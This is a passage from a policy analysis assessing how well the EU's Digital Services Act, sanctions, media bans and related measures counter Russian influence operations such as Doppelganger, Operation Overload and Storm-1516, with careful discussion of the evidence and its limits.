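The DSA made Doppelganger's advertisements much easier to study. Meta's public archive for the EU had covered only political advertisements, and Doppelganger did not declare its own as political. In August 2023 Meta extended the archive to all advertisements, as the Act required. *No Embargo In Sight*, a 2024 study by Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin for the non-profit AI Forensics, used the larger archive to look for coordinated campaigns.

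The researchers labelled about 3,000 advertisements by hand and trained a language model on them. They then used the model to find political advertisements among the 30 million that started in 16 EU countries in January and February 2024, and linked those that were copies, translations or rewordings of one another. This method is good at finding campaigns that repeat their advertisements, but it would miss an advertisement that ran only once.

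Researchers found 3,826 pro-Russian advertisements in France and Germany from August 2023 to March 2024, five to ten times the activity that earlier investigations had uncovered. Their reach added up to more than 38 million accounts, or about 139,000 a day in France and 37,000 in Germany. But this total counts an account once for each advertisement it was shown. If the average person saw ten, the campaign reached fewer than four million people.

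Meta flagged fewer than 20% of these advertisements as undeclared political advertising. For instance, it flagged none of 11 advertisements that reached 132,000 accounts in France on 8 and 9 September 2023. Some of them suggested that the United States had started the war in Ukraine to sell weapons.

The archive contains only advertisements that ran, so the 20% excludes any that Meta rejected beforehand. Suppose the agency had submitted 20,000 advertisements, and Meta had rejected 16,000 immediately and flagged 800 of the remaining 4,000 later. Outsiders would calculate a catch rate of 20%, while the true rate would be 84%. Only Meta knows the real numbers. Even so, more than 3,000 advertisements from a well-known operation ran without being flagged.

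Meta gave its account mainly in its regular threat reports. In August 2023 it called Doppelganger the "largest and most aggressively persistent" covert operation from Russia, but said it had little impact on the platform. In its report on early 2024, Meta argued that its defences had forced the operators to use less convincing web addresses and to disguise their text and images. The report showed five advertisements. Meta had blocked four before anyone saw them and the fifth a few hours after it was created. These examples show that Meta could recognise some of the advertisements automatically, but Meta chose them, so they are weak evidence of how often it succeeded.

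The studies also exposed a weakness in the archive. The DSA requires platforms to show who paid for an advertisement, but Meta let advertisers enter the name themselves. Doppelganger's operators invented people such as "Prof. Abel Johns". Other entries listed the beneficiary as "Fake" or a full stop.

### Doppelganger's retreat from Facebook

The 2025 study covered more than 8,000 advertisements in France, Germany, Italy and Poland from August 2023 to October 2024. Bouchaud and colleagues estimated what the agency paid for them by applying the prices in 480 leaked screenshots from 2022. The table gives their estimates, with monthly averages added. The figures for 2022 and early 2023 come from Meta and Reset Tech.

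| Period | Estimated spending on Meta | Monthly average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June–September 2022 | $105,000 | $26,000 |
| January–July 2023 | $20,000 | $3,000 |
| 17 August–September 2023 | $35,000 | $24,000 |
| October–December 2023 | $78,000 | $26,000 |
| January–March 2024 | $87,000 | $29,000 |
| April–July 2024 | $130,000 | $32,000 |

These figures show spending rising eightfold just as the DSA's duties began, but much of the increase may come from better data. The estimate for early 2023 relies on about 500 advertisements that Reset Tech found before the archive expanded, with only a broad price range for each. The comparison with 2022 is more reliable and suggests that the DSA did not reduce the campaign in its first year.

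Spending seems to have fallen later in 2024. The researchers' estimate for the whole period up to October equals the sum of the last four rows, even though those rows end in July. Either the researchers found almost no spending after July, or the last row covers seven months and its monthly average was only about $19,000.

The agency's own records support this. In minutes from June 2024, its staff complained that political advertising on Facebook had been "completely disabled" in Germany, though they still saw loopholes in France, Italy and Poland. They discussed using pictures without links and noted that cat videos were doing well. According to the EEAS, Doppelganger appears to have stopped this activity on Meta's platforms in 2025.

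This is the best evidence that any defence in Europe has worked against a foreign operation, because the operators described the problem themselves and outsiders later saw the result. The DSA may have contributed. The Commission opened its case against Meta, partly over deceptive advertising, on 30 April 2024, less than two months before the meeting. But the US Treasury had sanctioned the agency in March, AI Forensics had published its study in April, and Meta had been trying to block the operation since 2022. Any of these could have led to the change.

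Doppelganger remained active on X. Before Poland's 2025 election, monitors found 279 of its posts there, with more than 1.2 million views, and reported them through the channel that the DSA requires. According to *Regulatory Challenges & Gaps in Addressing Systemic Platform Abuse*, by Sessa, Miguel Serrano and McNamee, X replied that the posts did not break its rules. The EEAS judged the operation's overall activity in 2025 to be stable or slightly lower. Doppelganger registered fewer imitation web addresses than before but began to target Hebrew speakers.

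### Operation Overload

As in Spain, Overload's operators publish videos on Telegram, X and Bluesky that imitate well-known media, often with a cloned voice. They also email newsrooms and fact-checkers to ask whether the videos are true. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, the third report in a series with Reset Tech, counts more than 700 such emails since September 2024 and over 180 people and institutions whose names the fakes misused. If each email took an hour to deal with, together they would have taken one person about four months of work.

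Researchers date the operation's first known activity to the second half of 2023. There is less public evidence of who runs it than the leak provided for Doppelganger. Its themes closely match Russian interests and it targets countries such as Ukraine, Moldova and Armenia, but the EEAS describes it as aligned with Russia but unattributed.

Overload has grown. In 2025 it published every day and sometimes produced 20 videos in a day. Nearly half of its impersonation videos that year targeted Moldova and Armenia, and the share targeting France and Germany fell. The number of fakes targeting EU countries may not have fallen, though, because the total rose and the operation expanded to Poland and Romania.

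CheckFirst found that Bluesky had acted against most of the accounts involved, while X had done much less, even though X has had the DSA's strictest duties since 2023 and Bluesky is too small for them to apply. The two companies may have faced different numbers of accounts, so the comparison is not a fair test of their teams. But it suggests that a company's willingness to act can matter more than its status under the DSA.

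Overload was still running in November 2026. *Covert Russian network uses France’s riots to paint Macron’s government as weak* (Mukhina, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the operation had exploited unrest in France and that pro-Russian posts had drawn 2.8 million views. It is unclear how many of those views went to Overload's videos. The same month, The Insider reported that Overload's bots were recommending that Spain leave the EU and lift sanctions on Russia.

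### Storm-1516

Storm-1516 makes fewer fakes and puts more work into each. It might film an actor playing a nurse who claims to have treated a politician for drug addiction. A new account posts the video, a site posing as a news outlet writes it up as a scandal, and paid influencers share the article. An ordinary user may then see the story from someone they have followed for years.

Researchers at Clemson University described Storm-1516 in late 2023, and Microsoft named it. In May 2025 the French agency Viginum published an analysis of 77 of its campaigns since August 2023 and reported links to an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Germany publicly blamed the GRU that December. By September 2026, DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) referred to a public attribution to Russian military intelligence, although the EEAS had still classed the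 operation as unattributed in March. The EEAS is probably applying its own procedure, since the same report notes that the EU has sanctioned John Mark Dougan, a Moscow-based former American police officer whom investigators have linked to the operation's websites.

The EEAS found that Storm-1516's sources almost doubled their output in 2025. The operation built five networks totaling 453 websites that year, aimed at German, American, French, Moldovan and general audiences. It also relied less on Telegram channels and more on contracted influencers.

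Storm-1516 reaches more people than the other two. The EEAS says its content typically gets between 5,000 and 4 million views, and calls it the only operation of its kind that could draw genuine engagement and enter real public debates. Sessa and colleagues report that its campaign against Christian Democratic and Green politicians before Germany's 2025 election got more than 25 million views on several platforms, with help from accounts linked to the AfD. In another chapter, though, the EEAS cites Storm-1516 as an example of an operation whose AI videos look obviously fake and have little impact. Both descriptions could be right if most of its videos fail and a few do very well.

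The campaign remained active in autumn 2026. In September it tried to undermine trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves. In October it cloned the website of Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, to blame Ukraine for a Russian strike on Kramatorsk. Shandra (2026) reported in *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine* that the outlet itself got the copy taken down.

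### Why incident counts are a poor guide

The EEAS recorded 750 incidents of foreign manipulation from December 2022 to November 2023, 505 over roughly the following year and 540 in 2025. Recorded incidents therefore fell by a third after the DSA's duties began and then rose by 7%. But between the last two reports, the number of channels involved fell by almost three quarters, from about 38,000 to 10,500. Whether the problem grew or shrank in 2025 depends on which figure we use.

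The EEAS warns against using these totals to measure all foreign activity. It calls them a selective sample, and it does not monitor every region or language. X accounted for 88% of the posts and other content it recorded, which the EEAS attributes partly to easier data access there. A network on TikTok could therefore be larger than one on X and still add less to the total.

Better detection can make a shrinking problem look like a growing one. Suppose foreign operators run 1,000 campaigns in one year and monitors find 20% of them, or 200. The next year the operators run only 800, but monitors have more staff and better tools and find 40%, or 320. The recorded total has risen by 60% even though the real number has fallen by 20%. This may well have happened in Europe. The EEAS says in its report on its own activities that it expanded monitoring in 2025, and projects such as FIMI Defenders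 added many more observers. Losing access to data can have the opposite effect and make a growing problem look smaller. When Meta closed CrowdTangle, for example, researchers could no longer see some posts they would previously have been able to track.

Percentages can be even more misleading. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reported that Russia's use of fakes posing as trusted news media rose 850% in one year. That could mean 20 fakes became 190, or 2,000 became 19,000, which would call for very different responses.

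### What the platforms' takedown reports add

Platforms can see more than outside monitors, but their figures are no easier to interpret. Meta said in December 2024 that it had taken down about 20 new covert operations worldwide that year, and that it had disrupted 39 networks from Russia since 2017, more than from any other country. Google removed more than 23,000 accounts, mostly YouTube channels, in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 11,000 in the second. More than 7,700 of the channels removed in the second quarter belonged to Chinese operations and about 2,000 to Russian ones.

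Google's removal total fell by half in three months, but that doesn't show that foreign interference did too. A single network of Chinese spam channels can account for thousands of removals, while Storm-1516 might reach far more Europeans through only 20 influencers. Operators also replace deleted accounts, so a platform that deletes the same network ten times will report ten times as many deletions as one that keeps it out after the first deletion.

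These reports also contain little about the EU in particular. The EEAS cites two campaigns that Meta disrupted in 2025, both aimed at Africa and probably run on behalf of people in Russia. As with Doppelganger, the operators tried to avoid Meta's checks on political advertising.

### Has anyone isolated the DSA's effect?

No well-known study isolates the DSA's effect on foreign influence operations. The best comparable research concerns Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which threatened large platforms with fines if they failed to remove illegal content.

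Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko compared tweets by followers of far-right parties in Germany with those in Austria, a German-speaking country that did not have the law at the time. Hateful language about migration and religion declined in Germany relative to Austria. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz also found that posts became less hateful. They estimated that anti-refugee crimes fell by a further 1% for each additional standard deviation of local far-right social media use, but found no change in attitudes towards refugees.

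These studies suggest that a law can change what people see on a platform, and sometimes what they do. But the German law required platforms to delete illegal posts, which is a fairly clear task, while the DSA requires them to reduce risks from operations whose posts are mostly legal. Ordinary users may also tone down their posts to avoid deletion, whereas paid contractors are more likely to open new accounts.

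The DSA requires platforms to send their moderation decisions to a public database, which now holds billions of entries. Researchers have used it to compare how platforms moderate, but they can't use it to compare the periods before and after the rules took effect, because the largest platforms began submitting entries only in September 2023. The database also covers only decisions that affect users in the EU, and it doesn't reliably record whether an account belonged to a foreign operation.

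A study of foreign operations could compare Germany with German-speaking Switzerland, where users can read the same posts but the DSA does not apply. Suppose that before August 2023, every 1,000 users saw 50 of an operation's posts a month in Germany and 40 in Switzerland. A year later, the figures are 20 and 25. Exposure has fallen by 30 in Germany and by 15 in Switzerland, so the researchers would attribute the difference, 15 posts a month per 1,000 users, to the DSA.

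They would need several things that nobody outside the platforms has:

- Exposure by country for at least a year before August 2023, so that they could check whether the two countries had followed similar trends. Platforms may have deleted some of this data by now.
- One method for identifying the operation's accounts in both periods, including accounts that the platform never removed.
- A way to separate the DSA from other events, such as Twitter's change of owner in October 2022 and the sanctions on Doppelganger's operators.

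Even then, the estimate could be wrong in either direction. If the DSA led a platform to delete an account everywhere, Swiss users would benefit too, and the Act would look less effective than it was. If operators shifted their efforts from Germany to Switzerland, the Act would look more effective than it was. The researchers could test for the first problem by looking at measures that apply only in the EU, such as labels that Swiss users don't see.

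### Views by people and views by machines

Reach is also hard to measure because operators can buy views as easily as accounts. Monitors of the 2025 German election linked Overload to 48 accounts on X that posted its videos and more than 6,000 bots that spread them. If each bot loaded 100 posts, the bots would generate more than 600,000 views even if no voter saw the posts.

The EEAS found that Doppelganger's bots on X raised its view counts but did not produce genuine engagement. Most interactions with Reliable Recent News, a related group of sites that the Social Design Agency also runs, were not genuine either. The EEAS also noticed that one network of bots had boosted both Overload and Spamouflage, a Chinese operation with different aims. The bots probably belonged to a commercial supplier that promoted the posts each client sent it, in which case the number of reshares mostly reflects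 how much the client paid.

Doppelganger's Facebook advertisements are different, since Meta has a strong incentive to show advertisements to real people. But in the leaked screenshots from 2022, only about 0.5% of views led to a click. Bouchaud and colleagues give two estimates of total clicks for the period after August 2023, 123,000 and 192,000. At the estimated prices, each click cost the agency between about $1.70 and $2.70. The advertisements could still have influenced people who didn't click, because people can understand a cartoon at a glance.

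Storm-1516 is harder to dismiss because it uses influencers with real followers. In late 2023, a website linked to the operation published an invented story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts for $75 million. US Senator Thom Tillis later said that colleagues had raised the yachts when discussing aid to Ukraine. A story may matter more if it reaches a small group of legislators than if a large audience scrolls past it.

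### Do these operations change beliefs or votes?

The best-known study of people's actual exposure to a foreign influence operation looked at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts before the 2016 US presidential election. Gregory Eady and colleagues, writing in *Nature Communications* in 2023, linked surveys of almost 1,500 Americans to the Twitter accounts they followed. In the last month of the campaign, the respondents' feeds contained an average of about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and most of the heavily exposed were strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

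Christopher Bail and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2020. They followed 1,239 American Twitter users for about a month in late 2017 and found that interacting with the agency's accounts had no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour.

Both studies are good evidence against large effects from ordinary fake accounts on Twitter. They do not cover Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole from the Democrats and leaked, and neither could detect a very small effect. If an operation reached a million voters and changed one vote in 500, it would change 2,000 votes, and a survey of 1,500 people would almost certainly miss it. An effect that small can still matter in a close election. In the first round of Romania's 2024 election, only about 2,700 votes separated second place from third, and the second-place candidate would have faced Georgescu in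 the run-off.

Propaganda can persuade people who read it. In a 2024 experiment in *PNAS Nexus*, Josh Goldstein and colleagues showed Americans articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns. About 47% of those who read one agreed with its main claim, compared with 24% of those who had read nothing. Articles written by the AI model GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive, at 44%. But the participants had agreed to read the article and answered questions immediately afterwards. Voters who scroll past the headline or see replies mocking it may react differently.

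Long exposure to a source that people choose can influence votes. Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas studied Russian television in Ukraine, where reception depended partly on the local terrain. In the 2014 elections, pro-Russian parties did better where the signal was good. The effect was concentrated among people who already leaned towards Russia and was small among those with pro-Western views. Russian television in that study seems more comparable to Storm-1516's influencers, or to a Telegram channel that someone reads every morning, than to a bot on X.

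Conversations with AI could be more persuasive than any of these. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had Canadian and Polish voters discuss an election with a chatbot that argued for one candidate, and voters who had opposed that candidate moved toward them by around 10 percentage points. But the voters had agreed to take part and knew they were talking to an AI. A foreign operation would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot.

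None of these studies measured the effect of Doppelganger, Overload or Storm-1516 on European voters. The operators do not seem to know it either. In an internal paper, the Social Design Agency tried to measure its success by how often European fact-checkers had debunked its material, and recommended expanding to Italy and Spain. Its staff also collected foreign press reports about Doppelganger to show what they had achieved. A contractor that presents every exposure to its client as a success has a reason to continue even if it persuades no voters.

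### Weak enforcement or working defences?

Two of the three operations grew after the DSA's duties began, and critics of the platforms can argue that the operators carried on because they faced no serious obstacle. Meta ran thousands of advertisements for a company under EU sanctions, and X declined to act on 279 posts from an operation that researchers had been documenting for more than two years.

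More optimistically, operators may have to buy bots because platforms have made it hard to reach real people. The EEAS found that most operations fail to attract genuine engagement. Democracy Reporting International monitored six national elections in the EU from 2023 to 2025, as well as the European Parliament elections. It concluded that manipulation by domestic and foreign actors persists but is "limited in quantitative terms", and warned against overestimating the threat.

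But an operation may also reach few people simply because its propaganda is bad. Doppelganger attracted little genuine engagement on X even though X had left the reported posts online, probably because few people want to share a clumsy article from an account with no followers. X's ranking system may also have shown the posts to fewer people, but X has not published the data needed to establish this.

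Facebook's advertisements are a better test because the operators could pay to show them to people who had no interest in them. Meta's checks therefore mattered. They let thousands of advertisements through at first, and later made the method hard to use. That improvement came almost two years after Meta first reported the operation. Faster enforcement would probably have prevented tens of millions of views by real people, even if it had not changed any votes.

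Both views are less convincing for Storm-1516, which is the most successful of the three and depends least on fake accounts. If it pays an influencer with 300,000 genuine followers to share a staged video, X can delete every bot that reposted the video and most of the audience will remain. X would have to discover the payment, which may have gone through a bank or crypto wallet it cannot see.

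## What do the two laws leave out, and do other EU measures fill the gaps?

The people who run foreign influence operations mostly work outside the EU, where the DSA and the AI Act have little power over them. The DSA's strictest duties also do not cover some services that operators use, including platforms with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, private messaging, and the companies that supply domain names, servers and advertising space. Other EU measures address some of these gaps, mainly sanctions, a regulation on political advertising and arrangements for sharing information. Some of these measures make operations more expensive or keep material away from readers, while others only help people find out about the operations.

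### Telegram and the 45 million threshold

Telegram combines private chats with public channels that anyone can follow. Operators publish material on the channels for others to copy to larger platforms, and organisers in Romania used them to direct volunteers on TikTok. The DSA would require Telegram to assess such risks if it counted as a very large platform. Telegram reported 41 million monthly users in the EU in February 2024, according to Euronews' *Telegram still doesn't meet large platform requirements under DSA* (2024), and has since said only that it remains below the threshold for that status.

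It is open to dispute which parts of Telegram count as online platforms. Private chats do not, and Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* says only that "some non-essential elements" of the service may qualify. It puts the audience of those elements in February 2026 at "significantly fewer than 45 million". It is also unclear whom Telegram counts as a user. Under the Commission's guidance, a user is anyone who sees content on the service, which would include people who read public channels in a browser without an account.

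Suppose that 60 million people in the EU use Telegram each month, but only 40 million of them open a public channel. Another 8 million read channels in a browser without the app. Telegram would be below the threshold if it counted only the account holders who open public channels, but above it if it also counted the browser readers, for a total of 48 million. *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA* (Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón, 2026) points out that the Commission has the power to adopt a binding counting method but has not used it.

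Agence Europe's *WhatsApp named 26th very large online platform by DSA* reports that the Commission has already run a technical check on WhatsApp to distinguish people who used open channels from those who only sent private messages. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of the channels, for which it lists 51.7 million users. This is a good reason to check Telegram's figure too, but it doesn't show that the figure is false, since WhatsApp may be more popular in the EU. The Belgian regulator, BIPT, told Euronews in February 2025 that it thought Telegram was unlikely to exceed the threshold.

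BIPT supervises Telegram because the company's legal representative is in Belgium. BIPT's *Aggregated Annual Activity Report on the DSA for Belgium in 2025* describes three complaints that BIPT handled itself that year, all about Telegram. Two alleged that Telegram had no working system for reporting content. The third concerned how Telegram explains its moderation decisions and handles complaints about them, and BIPT had not finished analysing it by the end of the year. These checks are useful, but none would oblige Telegram to look for fake accounts.

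Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón describe an operation that benefits from this. While monitoring Hungary's 2026 election, their organisation, Democracy Reporting International, identified 19 Telegram channels in 19 languages, nearly all with the same branding and names that translate roughly as "common sense". The channels look like local news outlets but spread pro-Kremlin material. At their peak they had more than 220,000 subscribers combined, but by July they had fewer than 100,000. Each channel passed 10,000 subscribers almost overnight in 2025, which suggests that most of the subscribers were bought.

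Bought subscribers can also attract real ones. Telegram says it does not recommend trending content, but its search ranks channels by number of subscribers, and it suggests similar channels based on shared subscribers. An operator who buys 10,000 accounts could therefore move a channel up the search results. If the same accounts also subscribe to a genuine news channel, Telegram might suggest the fake one alongside it. Telegram does not have to examine this weakness, although a very large platform would.

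Telegram also appears to moderate lightly. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón report that on 23 July 2026, the DSA's public database showed about 12,000 moderation decisions by Telegram over 180 days, compared with more than 194,000 for WhatsApp Channels. The difference may partly reflect how often users report posts, and some of WhatsApp's removals may have been mistakes. But a sixteenfold difference between two similar services is hard to explain by user reports alone.

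Designation would bring Telegram under the Commission's supervision and give researchers a right to its data. It would not guarantee better moderation, as X's record shows. The threshold would still be a poor measure of influence in small countries, because it is based on users across the whole EU. A platform that reached every adult in Latvia and nobody else would have fewer than two million users, less than a twentieth of the number required.

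### Private messages

The DSA's rules for online platforms do not cover private messaging, however many people use it. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) excludes WhatsApp's messages and calls from the designation. According to the DSA's recitals, a group counts as public only if people can join without anyone deciding whom to let in. A group of 800 people whose administrator approves each member is therefore private, even if a false story about a candidate reaches all of them.

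This exclusion is reasonable, because few people would accept a law that made WhatsApp read private conversations to look for Russian propaganda, and end-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading them anyway. But an app can slow the spread of a message without knowing what it says. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a much-forwarded message to more than one chat at a time, and it later reported that the number of such messages had fallen by 70%. The DSA's rules on systemic risk don't apply to private messages, so Meta could remove this limit without breaching them.

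The other EU measures also do little about private messages. Sanctions can prevent an outlet from publishing a video, but they can't stop voters from forwarding it privately.

### Domain names, servers and advertising networks

European authorities can easily reach some of the companies that disinformation operations depend on. *Inside Doppelganger* (Bernhard, Hock and Thust, 2024) found that European firms supplied part of the internet infrastructure behind the cloned newspaper sites a year after the EU had sanctioned the Russian companies responsible. *Hacks and Propaganda* (2024), by the same journalists, traced technology used in Russian hacking and propaganda campaigns to two brothers from Moldova.

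The DSA's system for reporting illegal content to hosting companies can work against a site that copies *Le Monde*, because the newspaper can complain. But Storm-1516 builds hundreds of sites with invented names, such as "Leipzig Evening Courier", and the system works badly against these because no real newspaper has a trademark to defend and most of the articles are legal.

The DSA's advertising archives cover only ads that very large platforms show on their own services. If a contractor pays an advertising network to place a banner on 300 small news and weather sites, the DSA does not require anyone to put that banner in a public archive.

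### The ban on RT and Sputnik

Sanctions avoid many of these problems because they apply to a named outlet, person or company rather than to a type of service. On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in the EU by any means, including the internet. It has since added others, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) counted 26 banned outlets by June 2025. The ban covers RT's articles whether or not they are true, so platforms and internet providers do not have to judge the accuracy of each one.

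RT France challenged the ban, but the EU's General Court upheld it in July 2022. CORRECTIV notes that the court found the restriction on freedom of expression proportionate. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) says the court relied on the prohibition of propaganda for war in international law, and cites a legal scholar's argument that this reasoning could not easily justify a ban on other kinds of outlet. The EU would therefore find it harder to defend a ban on, for example, a Chinese broadcaster that misreports trade policy.

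Large platforms have mostly obeyed the bans. RT's German service lost its accounts in the EU on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and even Telegram, according to CORRECTIV. A named account is easy to block, so Telegram's compliance is weak evidence of how it would handle a network of unknown channels. Reposts are harder to stop. ISD's *Holding the line* (2025) found that roughly 2,450 accounts on X published about 49,100 posts linking to banned sites in May 2025.

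### How often are the banned sites still reachable?

Websites have been harder to block than accounts. Internet providers usually block sites through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name such as rt.com into the numerical address a browser needs to reach the site. A provider that enforces the ban withholds that address. Users can get round this by using another company's DNS server, and some devices do so by default. When ISD looked up one banned Russian site five times through a German provider, the provider's own servers blocked three of the requests. The other two went to a Russian internet company's server, which returned the address.

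*Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (Kristoff, Resing and colleagues, 2024) measured such blocking between August 2022 and September 2023. About 45% of the test points encountered at least one block on sites of the first banned outlets, compared with only 17% to 19% for outlets the EU added later. RT had also set up mirrors, which are copies of its sites under new names. Austrian providers blocked the Spanish-language mirrors, but providers in Spain did not.

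In a similar test in 2025, ISD tried to reach 58 domains belonging to banned outlets through the three largest internet providers in each of six countries. The providers blocked 247 of the 1,044 attempts, or 24%.

| Country | Domains blocked by the three largest providers, of 58 tested |
| --- | --- |
| Germany | 25 to 33 each |
| France | 14 to 28 each |
| Italy | More than two-thirds by one provider, none by the other two |
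| Czechia | 17 by the strictest provider |
| Poland | Fewer than 10 each |
| Slovakia | None |

The average gives an obscure site the same weight as a famous one, but even rt.com was blocked by only nine of the 18 providers. The EU bans outlets by name but publishes no official list of their domains, so each national authority or provider has to find the domains itself. Slovakia has an additional problem because the legal power its authorities had used to block pro-Russian sites expired in September 2022.

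Mirrors remain a weakness even where providers try to comply. *The achilles’ heel of EU’s media sanctions* (Maristany de las Casas and Reyes, 2025) found that more than a dozen copies of RT's content could be reached through Germany's three largest providers before the country's February 2025 election. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (DFRLab, 2026) reports that one mirror, which RT registered four days after the ban, was still open throughout the EU in April 2026. Authorities could let officials add new mirrors to a blocking list within hours, as some courts already allow for pirated football broadcasts.

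However, ISD found from commercial traffic estimates that most of the 58 domains had fewer than 1,000 monthly visitors from any one of the six countries. Five had more than 50,000 monthly visitors from Germany, even though providers there blocked the most consistently. This suggests that many of the remaining readers want RT enough to look for a way around the blocks, and RT's German site has videos showing them how. The ban probably does much more to keep RT from people who would have come across it by chance than from people who seek it out.

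### Did the ban change what people posted?

Caesmann and colleagues studied the ban's effect on Twitter by comparing users in five EU countries with users in Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which had not yet banned the outlets. They collected 775,616 English-language tweets about the war from 19 February to 15 March 2022. They measured how pro-Russian or pro-Ukrainian each tweet was by comparing its wording with that of Russian and Ukrainian government accounts.

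The ban reduced the average pro-Russian slant by 63% among users who had previously replied to or retweeted RT or Sputnik, and by 17% among other users. But the effect on the first group faded within days and was no longer distinguishable from zero by the second week. The most active pro-Russian accounts seemed unaffected, and a few may have posted more to make up for the missing outlets.

This is unusually good evidence, because the ban began suddenly and the study had a reasonable comparison group. However, it covers only two weeks and only tweets in English, and people can change what they post without changing what they believe. The 63% change is also small in absolute terms, because the average slant was small to begin with, and the share of these users' tweets that were clearly pro-Russian did not change significantly. Together with the blocking tests, the study suggests that the ban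 reduced the outlets' own reach but had little lasting effect on the supply of similar material.

### Sanctions on people and companies

The EU can also impose sanctions on individuals and firms, which freeze their assets, bar individuals from entering the EU and forbid anyone in the EU to supply those listed with money or resources. According to DFRLab, at least 69 people and 17 entities were on the EU's list by March 2026. Sanctions are the only EU tool that directly targets operators abroad. The freeze may not affect a contractor in Moscow with no European bank account, but a hosting company in Amsterdam that knowingly keeps serving that contractor risks prosecution.

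The Pravda network shows how little sanctions can achieve on their own. In 2025 the EU sanctioned the company behind it, Tigerweb, and the company's founder. DFRLab found the network still running more than 150 sites in early 2026. On 3 February, 20 of them published a story that Ukraine's president had admitted in a call with Belgium's prime minister that the front was collapsing. Their source was a small Belgian radio station that mainly covers entertainment, and DFRLab found no evidence that the call had taken place.

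The sites also republish RT and other banned outlets, which undermines the broadcasting ban. To stop them, authorities would have to get internet providers to block all 150 sites, or find the companies that host the sites and register their domain names. Neither happens automatically when the EU puts Tigerweb on a list.

Hosting companies can prepare for sanctions too. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned the two Moldovan brothers and their company, Stark Industries. In August the security firm Recorded Future reported that Stark had started moving its network to other companies before the sanctions took effect, apparently after news of them leaked. The sanctions did make work for the operators, who had to move thousands of servers' addresses, but customers could keep using the service under a new brand.

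### The regulation on political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers paid messages that come from political actors or are designed to influence a vote or a law, whether they appear on Facebook, on a small news site or on a billboard. It therefore covers the advertising networks that the DSA's archive misses. Each advertisement must carry a label and a notice of who paid, how much, and which election it concerns. Online advertisers may target people only with data that those people provided for that purpose, and may not use profiles based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions.

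The rule most relevant to foreign operations limits who can buy advertising about an election or referendum in the last three months before the vote. During that time, companies may sell it only to EU citizens, foreign residents entitled to take part in the vote, and organisations established in the EU that nobody outside the EU ultimately controls. Fines for breaking the regulation can reach 6% of a company's annual turnover.

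"Foreign" here means from outside the EU. Before Poland's 2025 election, journalists connected suspicious Facebook advertisements to a company in Vienna. If that company's owners were also in the EU, the new regulation would not have barred it from paying for the advertisements, though the notice would have had to name it. The rule also depends heavily on what buyers declare, because sellers must ask for this information and correct obvious errors but need not investigate every company's owners. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues observed in 2021 that foreign actors have less reason than domestic parties to follow a country's rules. A contractor willing to invent a professor to buy an advertisement would probably also invent a shareholder.

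Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the regulation applied. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would do the same, calling the requirements unworkable, and stopped in early October. Both companies objected to how broadly the regulation defines political advertising.

The withdrawal closed the two largest online advertising markets to honest foreign sponsors but changed less for dishonest ones. Doppelganger's operators had never declared their advertisements as political, and Meta had missed most of those that ran. A ban on political advertising depends on the platform's ability to recognise it. In the months after the withdrawal, Hungarian media reported that advertisements by governing-party politicians were still appearing on Facebook. Those advertisers used their own names, so they should have been much easier to detect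 than a Russian front company.

The withdrawal also has drawbacks. New parties lose a cheap way to reach voters, and researchers lose the category of declared political advertisements, which they used to search first. Researchers can still search the DSA's general archive, but they have to pick out the political messages from millions of commercial advertisements.

The regulation may be more useful against paid influencers. If a company pays 50 people to praise a candidate on TikTok, those posts are political advertising even though TikTok receives no money. In a case like Romania's, the agency that hired the influencers would have to record who was paying and pass that information on. This would raise the operator's costs and risk of exposure, but only if the agency is in the EU and somebody checks its records.

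### VIGINUM and France's strategy

France's VIGINUM, created in 2021, is probably the best-known national agency for detecting foreign operations. It reports to the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and searches publicly available data for foreign involvement and artificial amplification. It has published detailed reports on the Pravda network and Storm-1516, among other subjects.

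By itself, VIGINUM only improves knowledge, because it cannot delete a post, fine a platform or freeze a bank account. But a newsroom that receives a suspicious video can compare it with the methods described in VIGINUM's reports, and EU governments can use the same reports to decide whom to sanction. In the case of the Pravda network, sanctions came more than a year after exposure, and the sites have continued to operate since.

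A strategy for 2026 to 2030 gives VIGINUM a larger role. According to EU DisinfoLab, the strategy combines enforcement of the DSA with oversight of AI risks, better attribution and closer European cooperation. The link to the DSA could be the most valuable part, because VIGINUM could document when a platform repeatedly lets the same network return.

Smaller countries would struggle to copy this model because they have fewer analysts and perhaps one operation a year to practise on. They could use VIGINUM's findings, but France looks first for operations aimed at France. A campaign in Lithuanian that doesn't mention France might go unnoticed unless Lithuania has its own investigators or the countries pool their work.

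### The European Democracy Shield

Pooling such work is one of the main purposes of the European Democracy Shield, which the Commission presented on 12 November 2025. The Shield is a policy plan, not a law, so it creates no new offence and gives the Commission no new power over platforms. The Shield builds partly on existing arrangements, including the disinformation code's rapid response system and a network through which EU governments have exchanged alerts about foreign disinformation since 2019.

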